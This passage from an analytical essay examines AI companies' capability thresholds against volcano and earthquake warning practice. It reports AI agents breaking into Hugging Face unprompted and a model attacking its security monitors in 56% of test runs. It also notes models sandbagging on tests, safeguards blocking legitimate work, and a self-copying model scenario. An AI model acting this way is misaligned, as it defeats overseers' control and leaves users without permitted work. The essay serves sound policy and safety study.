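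The models may also have crossed the Critical threshold without anyone noticing. A model can qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. A break-in that nobody asked for looks like some evidence of this, but OpenAI's account gives no rating for the unreleased model, and a single intrusion doesn't show that the target was well defended.

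A better capability test might not have prevented the attack, because the attack also depended on what the models were inclined to do. OpenAI later built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra, a newer model, never did. A scale based only on capability would still rank Astra as more dangerous than Sol, because Astra is more capable.

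### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. It based the conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

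OpenAI was also pausing other work at about the same time, and it is easy to credit the threshold with too much of this:

| What OpenAI paused | Stated reason | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face incident | A limited form fairly quickly, then case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra | Making its training systems more secure after the incident | After two weeks |
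| Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | Critical abilities could not be ruled out | In stages; much of it was still paused on August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Time to set higher standards for safety and security | August 28 |

OpenAI has given inconsistent explanations for the two-week pause. On August 18 it said it was slowing down because of both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. That day it also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On September 1 it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure. The timing supports this last account, because earlier in the week of the Astra announcement Michael Dalton of OpenAI told a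 security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, the first model it had placed there. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

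This is strong evidence, and the software's maintainers can check the two new flaws themselves. The written criterion requires attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems, however, and the evidence does not quite show that it was met, because the detailed examples involve one browser and one operating system.

The precautionary trigger put stricter controls in place 25 days before OpenAI had confirmed the danger. The warning came before the release, but it may have been late for development, because OpenAI had already trained a model this capable under weaker security rules. Nobody knows when during training the model crossed the threshold.

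OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public soon, but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI would then expand access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. This was a partial stand-down, in which OpenAI relaxed some restrictions on the work but left the model's rating unchanged.

### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress that the company expects, as well as one it has observed. Its statements about the threshold changed several times in three months. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces most of them:

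| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public Risk Report: early indicators suggest that progress has sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | Prospectus for its share offering: Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| November 2 | First amendment: this has already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
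| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2: the model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is "uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two statements can both be true. Anthropic based the November 10 determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, while the system card concerned one existing model. That model did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's researchers, an ability that would also have met the threshold. METR (2026), which tested the model before release, also thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. Even so, someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood the company's position. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be held liable for misleading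 investors in a prospectus, which may be why Anthropic disclosed the determination there first.

The determination may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, almost four months earlier. One of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version of its August report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

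METR's broader estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That range is too wide to show whether the company is above or below a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Mowshowitz also objected to the decision in the Mythos 5.2 system card.

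Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes forecasts for future models, which are presumably central to a determination based on expected progress.

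The consequences of the determination are also unclear. Anthropic told investors that it was evaluating the implications. Its policy describes plans to record critical development work and to use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, but it does not require a halt. Anthropic's two promises to delay could now apply, but they depend on how far ahead it is or on how careful its competitors are. Anthropic would have to say whether either condition is met.

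### Why none of these counts as a plain false alarm

Researchers could classify volcano alerts as timely, late or missed because they knew when each eruption began. For AI thresholds there is no such date, so any classification is provisional:

| Case | Classification | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini models, cyber alert threshold | Timely so far | Critical level not reached as of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
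| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | Precautionary | No confirmation |
| OpenAI models treated as High | Precautionary | No confirmation that the first ones had crossed |
| Mythos Preview | Outside the scheme | Safer version released after two months |
| Hugging Face incident | Missed event; unclear whether a threshold was crossed | Similar behaviour at other developers |
| Astra | Precautionary; timely for release, possibly late for development | OpenAI confirmed the level after 25 days |
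| Anthropic's research threshold | Precautionary, possibly late | Disputed |

Showing that one of these was a false alarm would require evidence that the model lacked the dangerous ability. A developer can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it once, as with Astra's attacks, but a failed test may only mean that the testers failed to draw the ability out. A lack of misuse doesn't settle the question either, since it could mean that the safeguards worked or that the model was harmless. Companies also have little commercial reason to keep studying a model they have replaced.

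In the mid-2025 laboratory trial, AI gave novices no clear advantage on the core tasks. This is the closest thing to evidence of a false alarm, and it suggests that the biology safeguards introduced that year may have been premature. But the trial was too small to be conclusive, and it did not measure what a more skilled or persistent attacker could do.

Before companies had thresholds, OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 as a general precaution, and the model turned out to be harmless, as Mowshowitz recalls in *Claude Mythos*. He still thinks the concern was reasonable at the time, and any warning should be judged by whether it was reasonable when it was given.

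False alarms may be harder to find than missed warnings with AI thresholds, unlike with earthquake alerts. The absence of proven false alarms is therefore weak evidence that companies have set their triggers too high.

Companies also don't always treat ambiguous results as a reason for caution. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation, which is not among the four in its main policy. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to be saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both doubts are sensible, but in biology Anthropic had treated its inability to rule out a dangerous ability as a reason to add safeguards.

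### Costs to users

The safeguards also affect people doing legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. The monitors may slow or stop harmless tasks, including long-running ones and some that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user may be able to review the action and continue. When a company uses the model through its own software, the task simply stops, which could be much more disruptive if nobody is watching.

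OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests of attempts to get around safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no matching figure for how often Astra blocks legitimate work, so nobody outside the company can estimate the harm from false alarms for the break-even calculation.

Restricting a model can also make people less safe. OpenAI acknowledged to Axios that the limits on Astra would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their systems. An evacuation can similarly expose people to disease in crowded shelters. Giving defenders access first reduces the harm, but a small organisation that can't get into the programme still faces attackers who may be using other models.

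Anthropic sells one model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, to all users on November 9. Organisations that need fewer restrictions for cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Most customers therefore get the new model without waiting, but some researchers have to apply for the version they need.

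The measures burden the developers too. Monitoring uses computing power, and OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It did not give figures, or separate what it spent because of Astra from what it would have spent anyway after the Hugging Face incident.

### Trust in the companies' commitments

Companies have drawn more public criticism for changing their commitments than for applying unnecessary safeguards. When Axios reported OpenAI's delay of Astra, it noted that six months earlier Anthropic had withdrawn its own commitment to pause. A week later Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating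 AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the company's doubled pace with chief executive Dario Amodei's calls to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

Anthropic can reply that since February it has openly said it wants the whole industry to slow down together. That is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the earlier promise. These criticisms come from journalists and commentators who follow the companies closely, so they don't show whether customers or governments now give less weight to Anthropic's announcements.

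The difference between the public and private versions of the August report may do more lasting damage, because it concerns the evidence. METR suggested that describing the acceleration as "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions fit a figure of 1.97, but "less than two" suggests that the threshold is still some way off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also used a definition of the threshold that the company had updated since its previous report. USGS made a similar mistake at Long Valley in 1984, when it changed its alert scale while lowering the alert.

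OpenAI came closer to keeping its promise, which was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate protections. It never stopped all work on Astra, and it restarted its largest training run four days before announcing that the model was Critical. This fits the wording of the framework, because by then OpenAI had decided which protections were enough. But the company had written that standard and judged its own model against it within a few weeks. Newman and colleagues had objected to the same arrangement at Google in 2025, when the response was only to prepare more safeguards. This arrangement matters more when the company is deciding whether to resume training a model that can break into well-defended computers.

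## How to design AI capability thresholds

AI companies could borrow much from volcano and earthquake warning systems, but AI models differ from volcanoes in several ways that each change how a threshold should work.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a volcano, some AI models can recognise a test and may do badly on purpose, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than a quiet seismometer. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, suppose a third of the dangerous models that the better test would have caught did badly on purpose. A clean result would then leave a 2.3% chance that a model is dangerous, instead of 0.6%. Companies can also tune a model, deliberately or not, to stay below a published score. Testers therefore need some tests that neither the model nor its training team has seen.

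An AI company can lose sales by reporting that its model is dangerous, so someone outside the company has to check the report. A volcano observatory doesn't profit from its volcano, so it doesn't lose income by raising the alert level. Its staff may still feel pressure from people who do profit from it, as they did at Long Valley.

The Japan Meteorological Agency can also use records of past eruptions to see how many earthquakes came before each one and set its trigger accordingly. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so companies have to rely on experts' estimates and on models of how harm might happen, which call for wider margins. However, AI testers can repeat an experiment as often as they like, which is a large advantage over volcanologists, who cannot rerun an eruption to test what triggers it.

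Volcanic unrest often dies down, and officials can then lower the alert. A model that can write a working cyberattack today will still be able to do so next year, and its successors will probably be better at it, so a company can't wait for the danger to pass. But the company can control the hazard itself by stopping training or withholding a model, while officials at Pinatubo could only move people out of the way.

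No published work seems to apply volcano or earthquake warning practice to AI thresholds. The nearest is *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), which fits companies' thresholds into the prevention and early-warning phases of China's emergency system. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, but the paper does not examine how well earthquake warnings have worked. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, from the Centre for Future Generations, draws its lessons from nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. The design rules below are therefore inferences from the volcano and earthquake record, and nobody has tested most of them on AI.

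### Several rungs, with cheap responses low down

Suppose that releasing a model that has crossed a threshold, with no special protection, would do an expected 1,000 units of harm. The company has three possible responses. All the numbers are invented, and each row includes the measures in the rows above it:

| Response | Total cost | Harm averted | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | 1 | 10% (100) | 1/100 = 1% |
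| Restricted access | 20 | 50% (500) | 19/400 = 4.75% |
| Pause | 200 | 90% (900) | 180/400 = 45% |

Each trigger is a probability that the model has crossed the threshold. It equals the extra cost of a response divided by the extra harm the response averts, as in the evacuation example. The 1,000 units already account for the chance that nobody would misuse the model, so the trigger leaves that out. Extra testing averts harm only if people act on the results.

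A company that could only pause or do nothing would do nothing until the chance reached 22% (200/900). Adding restricted access as a middle option lets it act much earlier. At a 10% chance, restricting access has an expected total cost of 70 units, compared with 100 for doing nothing and 210 for a pause.

The triggers move a long way when the assumptions change. In the table below, a pause that rivals do not join averts 60% of the harm instead of 90%:

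| Case | Extra testing | Restricted access | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1% | 4.75% | 45% |
| Harm ten times larger | 0.1% | 0.475% | 4.5% |
| Rivals do not join the pause | 1% | 4.75% | Never |
| Both changes | 0.1% | 0.475% | 18% |

Even if the company is certain that the model has crossed the threshold, a pause must avert at least 68% of the original harm to be worthwhile. If the harm is ten times larger, pausing alone becomes worthwhile at an 18% probability that the model has crossed. Anthropic's case against pausing alone therefore depends on how much harm is at stake as well as on what its rivals do. Rivals can also make restricted access less effective. If restricting access averts only 20% of the harm because criminals can use another company's model, the trigger probability for restricting it rises from 4.75% to 19%.

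The test results from the earlier example of 1,000 models fit onto this ladder:

| Evidence | Chance of a crossing | Response if harm is 1,000 | Response if harm is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result, better test | 0.6% | None | Restricted access |
| Clean result, weaker test | 2.3% | Extra testing | Restricted access |
| Positive result, weaker test | 24% | Restricted access | Pause |
| Positive result, better test | 32% | Restricted access | Pause |

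Two people can agree completely about a test and still disagree about whether to pause, because they disagree about how large the harm could be. If the potential harm is large enough, even a clean result from a good test does not justify an unrestricted release.

Few real numbers are available for such a ladder. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's 20% estimate for the computing overhead of monitoring, but nobody has published a comparable figure for how much harm monitoring prevents.

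Experts broadly favour having several threshold levels. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Multiple tiers of capability thresholds received an average rating of 0.90. The experts opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), were neutral about exactly two tiers of risk threshold (0.02) and only mildly favoured more than two (0.50).

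These ratings record expert opinion and don't show what works. The experts gave them before any company had announced that a model had reached a trigger, and Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea. The arithmetic is more helpful than the survey for deciding how many levels to have. A scale needs one level for each response that has the lowest expected loss at some probability. OpenAI's old Low and Medium levels did not meet this standard because neither had its own response.

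A company could also take a series of small steps without ever making a hard decision. Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director worried about this kind of "frog-boiling effect" when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Campi Flegrei, where the alert stayed yellow while the earthquakes grew much stronger, shows that the worry is realistic. The most serious step therefore needs its own trigger, and a company should not be able to avoid that step by pointing to the smaller ones it has already taken.

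### A trigger below the threshold

The margin between a trigger and its threshold has to cover error in the test, growth in ability before the next test, and further growth while staff build safeguards. A company can calculate it. Suppose the threshold is a 40-hour time horizon on hacking tasks, and make these assumptions:

- The true horizon could be 2.3 times the estimate, the margin of error METR found for Claude Opus 4.5 on its expanded test.
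- The horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026.
- The company tests every six months and needs three months to build safeguards.

The horizon could grow 3.8-fold in those nine months, so the trigger should be 40/(2.3 × 3.8), or about 4.6 hours. Testing every 12 weeks would raise the trigger to about 7.5 hours, and also having the safeguards ready in advance could raise it to about 11.6 hours. A company that tests often and prepares its safeguards early can therefore let its models become more capable before it has to act. Google gives no figure for its own buffer, but it could publish a calculation like this one.

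The best argument against a numerical margin is that Anthropic's tests could not establish its sixfold buffer. A made-up margin is worth little, but one based on measured error and growth can be revised when the measurements change. Publishing the assumptions behind it would also let outsiders see when the margin had become too small.

The margin in the example is almost ninefold, so most new models might pass the trigger as soon as they are trained. People learn very little from a warning that is nearly always on, as the road-salting experiment suggested. A trigger this low therefore suits only a response that takes little effort, such as testing more closely and starting work on safeguards.

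*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly recommends that staff on a government-led project be required to report a capability when it is still well below the level dangerous enough to justify a pause. Even a short lead was useful with Astra, because stricter controls were in place before OpenAI confirmed the model's level.

### A probability beside each level

As the earlier test results showed, "cannot rule out" can mean a 2% chance or a 32% chance. On the ladder above, a 2% chance calls for more testing and a 32% chance calls for restricted access. If the company stated the probability, readers could check whether it was applying its own triggers.

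Koessler and colleagues describe how to connect such probabilities to a capability threshold. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses a risk model, which describes how the harm would happen, to find the level of AI capability that would push the risk above that limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance per year of a successful biological attack, and ten groups a year would seriously try. Each group can then have at most about a 0.1% chance of success. If each group's chance without AI is 0.05%, an AI model crosses the threshold when it more than doubles that chance.

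These numbers are also invented, but they show how demanding such a rule would be. The 2025 laboratory trial could not have ruled out a doubling, even if completing its core tasks were equivalent to making a weapon, because too few people completed them.

Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them, partly because companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. The experts in the survey also agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22), but were neutral about a strict rule against releasing models above the threshold (0.00). They also worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

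Companies have so far put few numbers on their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored an earlier Anthropic policy 25% on defining its thresholds quantitatively. The paper found one threshold for AI research fairly precise, but Anthropic had not explained how it would measure that threshold.

False precision, the usual complaint about such estimates, matters less when the triggers are far apart. With triggers of 4.75% and 45%, any estimate from 5% to 44% leads to restricted access, so staff need to agree only on a range, not an exact figure. They need to investigate further only when the range includes a trigger. They can make a low estimate harder to manipulate by collecting separate estimates before anyone discusses them, as the scientists on Montserrat did.

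A published probability also needs to come with a recommended action, because people may dismiss a low number when they see it alone, as some students did in the road-salting experiments.

### Assessors who do not bear the cost

An AI company bears most of the cost of restricting its model but only part of the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Suppose it would bear a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation. Its break-even probabilities would then be ten times those on the ladder, or 10% for extra testing and 47.5% for restricted access, and no probability would be high enough to justify a pause. If a model had a 32% chance of having crossed the threshold, the company would choose more testing, even though the full harm would justify restricting access. Staff could reach this result without lying, by weighing costs they can see against harm that falls mostly on other people.

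The difference may be even larger, because some of the sales that a cautious company loses go to a rival. Those lost sales are a cost to the company but not to society as a whole.

The survey's clearest results concern this problem:

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
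| Accredited third parties should check whether a model exceeds one | 1.28 |
| State bodies should check | 0.89 |
| AI companies should check | 0.79 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

People from the private sector were less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model exceeded a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 compared with 1.33 for everyone else. They still mildly agreed on average, even though they have the most to lose.

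An outside assessor can also have conflicts of interest, especially if the company chooses and pays it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and answer to an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the idea, but they also know the practical difficulties better than most.

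Outside audits have limits even when the auditor is honest. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and think the top two are not feasible yet. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, so for now they have to rely on much of what the company tells them.

Separating the assessor completely from officials and the company would also cause problems. Fearnley and Beaven found that scientists need to know what officials will do with a warning. An assessor who never talks to a company's engineers will miss things. A reasonable division is for an independent assessor with full access to staff and evidence to estimate the probability, a panel that includes the government to set the triggers, and the company to carry out the response. The company could publicly dispute the assessor's estimate but not change it.

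### Responses fixed in advance, with limited discretion

Officials at Armero had a map of the danger but had not agreed on what would trigger an evacuation, and an official at L'Aquila improvised the message to the public. If an AI company waits until a model has crossed a threshold to choose its response, it will be choosing when delay does the most harm and when the staff who built the model most want to release it.

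Anthropic has the most experience of the opposite problem, in which staff can spend months meeting a requirement that someone wrote years earlier for a danger that has since changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the policy's rewrite, says that some of the old requirements "were distorting our safety efforts". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic lowered no existing safeguards when it dropped the pause, and that it added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements. The risk of outdated requirements is a good argument against detailed lists of controls for models that don't exist yet, but a weaker one against fixing who must act, how quickly, and what happens if they do nothing.

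A company can fix those things by making the response a default. Staff may always do more, but they may do less only for a limited time, with written reasons and approval from someone outside the product team. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alarms is a small version of this. If it works, OpenAI could extend it to reviews that take days.

In the survey, experts gave only weak support (0.50) to using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development, and they disagreed about this more than about almost any other statement. Support was higher (0.83) when the statement specified that the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. A default pause that ends when the safeguards are ready may therefore be easier to agree on than one that depends on capability alone, as long as someone other than the company judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

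The response to crossing a threshold must be specific, or people will have to guess what to do, as mayors did when deciding whether to close beaches during the Nankai advisory. If the response is "restricted access", the company should specify which customers lose access, who tells them, and whether its own staff can keep using the model.

Governments also need to be able to carry out the response that a threshold triggers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone has to detect it, one agency has to take charge, and that agency needs legal power to have the computers shut down. The paper lists varied scenarios and rates what a government would have to do in each, instead of estimating how likely each crisis is.

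In one pilot study of response capabilities, bringing institutions together quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, so one gap could defeat the whole response. The study rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, so the ranking could easily change. Ranking capabilities this way is still useful, because a government can prepare these responses while experts argue about where a threshold lies.

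### Clearances that expire and restrictions that can end

An existing AI model can become more capable as users keep finding better tools and prompts for it. Deciding when an all-clear should end is therefore more urgent for AI than deciding when an alert should end, which is what volcano and earthquake agencies worry about.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when any of its assumptions stops being true. They expect some findings to become misleading within days or weeks. They would combine periodic in-depth reviews with automated monitoring, and add a new review after any major release or serious incident. A company could apply the same rule to its own tests, for example by treating a model as unassessed six months after its last test, or once a similar model has done much better with new tools.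 Retesting takes skilled staff away from newer models, so the company should start with the models that have the most users or the weakest safeguards.

It should also be possible to lift restrictions, either because better evidence shows that the model never had the ability or because the ability has become less dangerous. If defenders repair most of the software flaws that a model can find, the expected harm might fall from 1,000 units to 400. The trigger for restricted access would then rise from 4.75% to about 11.9%, and a model with an 8% chance of having crossed the capability threshold could come off the restricted list without any change to the model.

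A company eager to sell the model could abuse such a rule. The assessor who raised the level should therefore also decide whether to lower it, on evidence at least as strong. The trigger for lowering the level should be below the trigger for raising it, so that small changes in an estimate don't switch the response on and off. For example, the level could rise when the estimated chance reaches 4.75% and fall only after two independent tests put it below 3%. PHIVOLCS' two-week wait at Pinatubo served a similar purpose, but waiting alone would do little for AI, because the passage of time isn't evidence that a model is harmless.

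Each restriction also needs a review date, like the one-month review at Mount St. Helens, and a list of the evidence required to lift it. For Claude Mythos Preview, these would have helped customers plan and let outsiders check Anthropic's decision. Restrictions on publishing weights are the exception, because nobody can reimpose them once the weights are public.

### Hazards that are not on the list

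Any list of thresholds will leave something out. Anthropic's, for example, did not include the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. A company therefore also needs a general rule for capabilities it did not anticipate.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten incidents. The criteria led them to escalate five, issue a lower-level alert for two, and discard three. They drew on rules from other fields, such as the requirement that countries report even one case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. The new criteria similarly call for immediate escalation if a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals its weights, or its developer loses control of it, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

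Existing laws often apply only after harm has occurred. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may never learn what a thief did with the weights, so a rule like this can delay action past the point when it would be most useful.

Their criteria also let an assessor pool small incidents with the same cause. For example, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. One such image might count as a moderate harm, but millions together are a severe harm. For ongoing harms, such as distress among chatbot users, Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance and raising the alarm when the rate changes abnormally. Volcanologists similarly judge unrest against a volcano's background activity. This method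 can miss a harm that grows slowly, because the background rate rises with it.

Ten incidents are too few to validate the criteria, and Gomez and colleagues chose incidents that were already well known. They did not include a large set of trivial incidents, so their test cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would produce. The severity scale also needs work. They report that pooling allowed two incidents to pass the severity test, but also that neither reached the required level in any one category of harm, so they seem to have relied on their own judgement to pass them.

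A former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposes a more open-ended approach in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Company experts and government officials would meet every week to review incidents and near misses and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. One senior White House official would then be responsible for deciding what to do. According to the article, OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and by then they had carried out more than 17,000 actions. A group that pooled reports from both companies might have made the connection sooner.

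People who are asked to imagine the worst will often find something alarming, and officials may stop listening. A general rule should therefore allow only a short response that causes little disruption. Anthropic's improvised 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is a good example. Any senior safety researcher or outside tester could have the power to call for such a review, and the company would need further evidence to extend the restriction past the review.

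### Public scores for past calls

AI companies should keep a record of what they believed about each model, when they believed it, and what they later learned. The international volcano survey drew on a similar record.

Companies have no catastrophes to count, so they would have to score forecasts of smaller events. Staff could estimate the chance that the next model will pass an alert threshold within six months, that outsiders will find a way around a safeguard, or that a model will solve a task when it has ten times the computing budget. Suppose they give 20 separate events a 10% chance each. If they are right, about two should happen, and there is only about a 4% chance that five or more will. If the true chance of each event were 30%, the chance of five or more would be about 76%. A year or two of forecasts could therefore expose serious overconfidence.

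The Brier score, which Aspinall and Wadge used on Montserrat, suits this purpose because forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe. A company could still improve its score by choosing easy questions, so an outsider should choose the questions. The company could leave any forecasts that would reveal commercial plans with an auditor until they were no longer sensitive. Good scores on small events would not prove that the same staff could judge the risk of a catastrophe, but bad scores would be a strong reason to doubt it.

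Scoring could make people afraid to warn if the public counts every false alarm as a failure. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet describes how afraid people are of seeming to have "cried wolf" about an AI model. A well-set low trigger produces mostly false alarms, as in the Auckland example, so a fair score would use the stated probability as well as the outcome.

Staff also have to be willing to record their mistakes. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, as Gomez and colleagues note, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the same for AI incidents. The L'Aquila trial shows why blame is a problem, since scientists who fear prosecution have a reason to say as little as possible.

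### Rules shared across developers

On the worked ladder, a pause is worthwhile at a 45% chance of a crossing if rivals join it, but never if one company pauses alone. Shared rules can therefore justify responses that no company would choose by itself. They also make each company's reports easier to understand. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that companies' different schemes have allowed useful experiments but made it hard to see the overall risk and each developer's part in it.

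Without shared rules, companies tend to judge a new model against those their rivals have already released. Koessler and colleagues warn against this. If five companies in turn each release a model that is 10% riskier than the last one, the risk rises by 61%, although no company has raised it much. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before these models existed, would show the whole increase.

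Voluntary agreement has been unreliable. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had not published a safety framework by the end of 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. But a framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI offers some common ground. Its "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk are much like Google's alert thresholds and critical levels. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory. The experts in the survey also supported international harmonisation (1.14), though less strongly than outside verification.

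If a shared rule made every company rely on the same flawed test, they could all miss the same ability, and no company would have a different result to make the others suspicious. A single scale can also fit some hazards badly, as USGS found when Hawaii still needed a separate alert for volcanic gas.

The USGS's solution would also suit AI. Developers could use the same definitions of the levels, the same minimum response at each level and the same way of reporting probabilities. They could still keep several different tests and add alerts for hazards specific to their own products. A company that sells models to biology laboratories, for example, might need an extra level that a company making coding tools does not.
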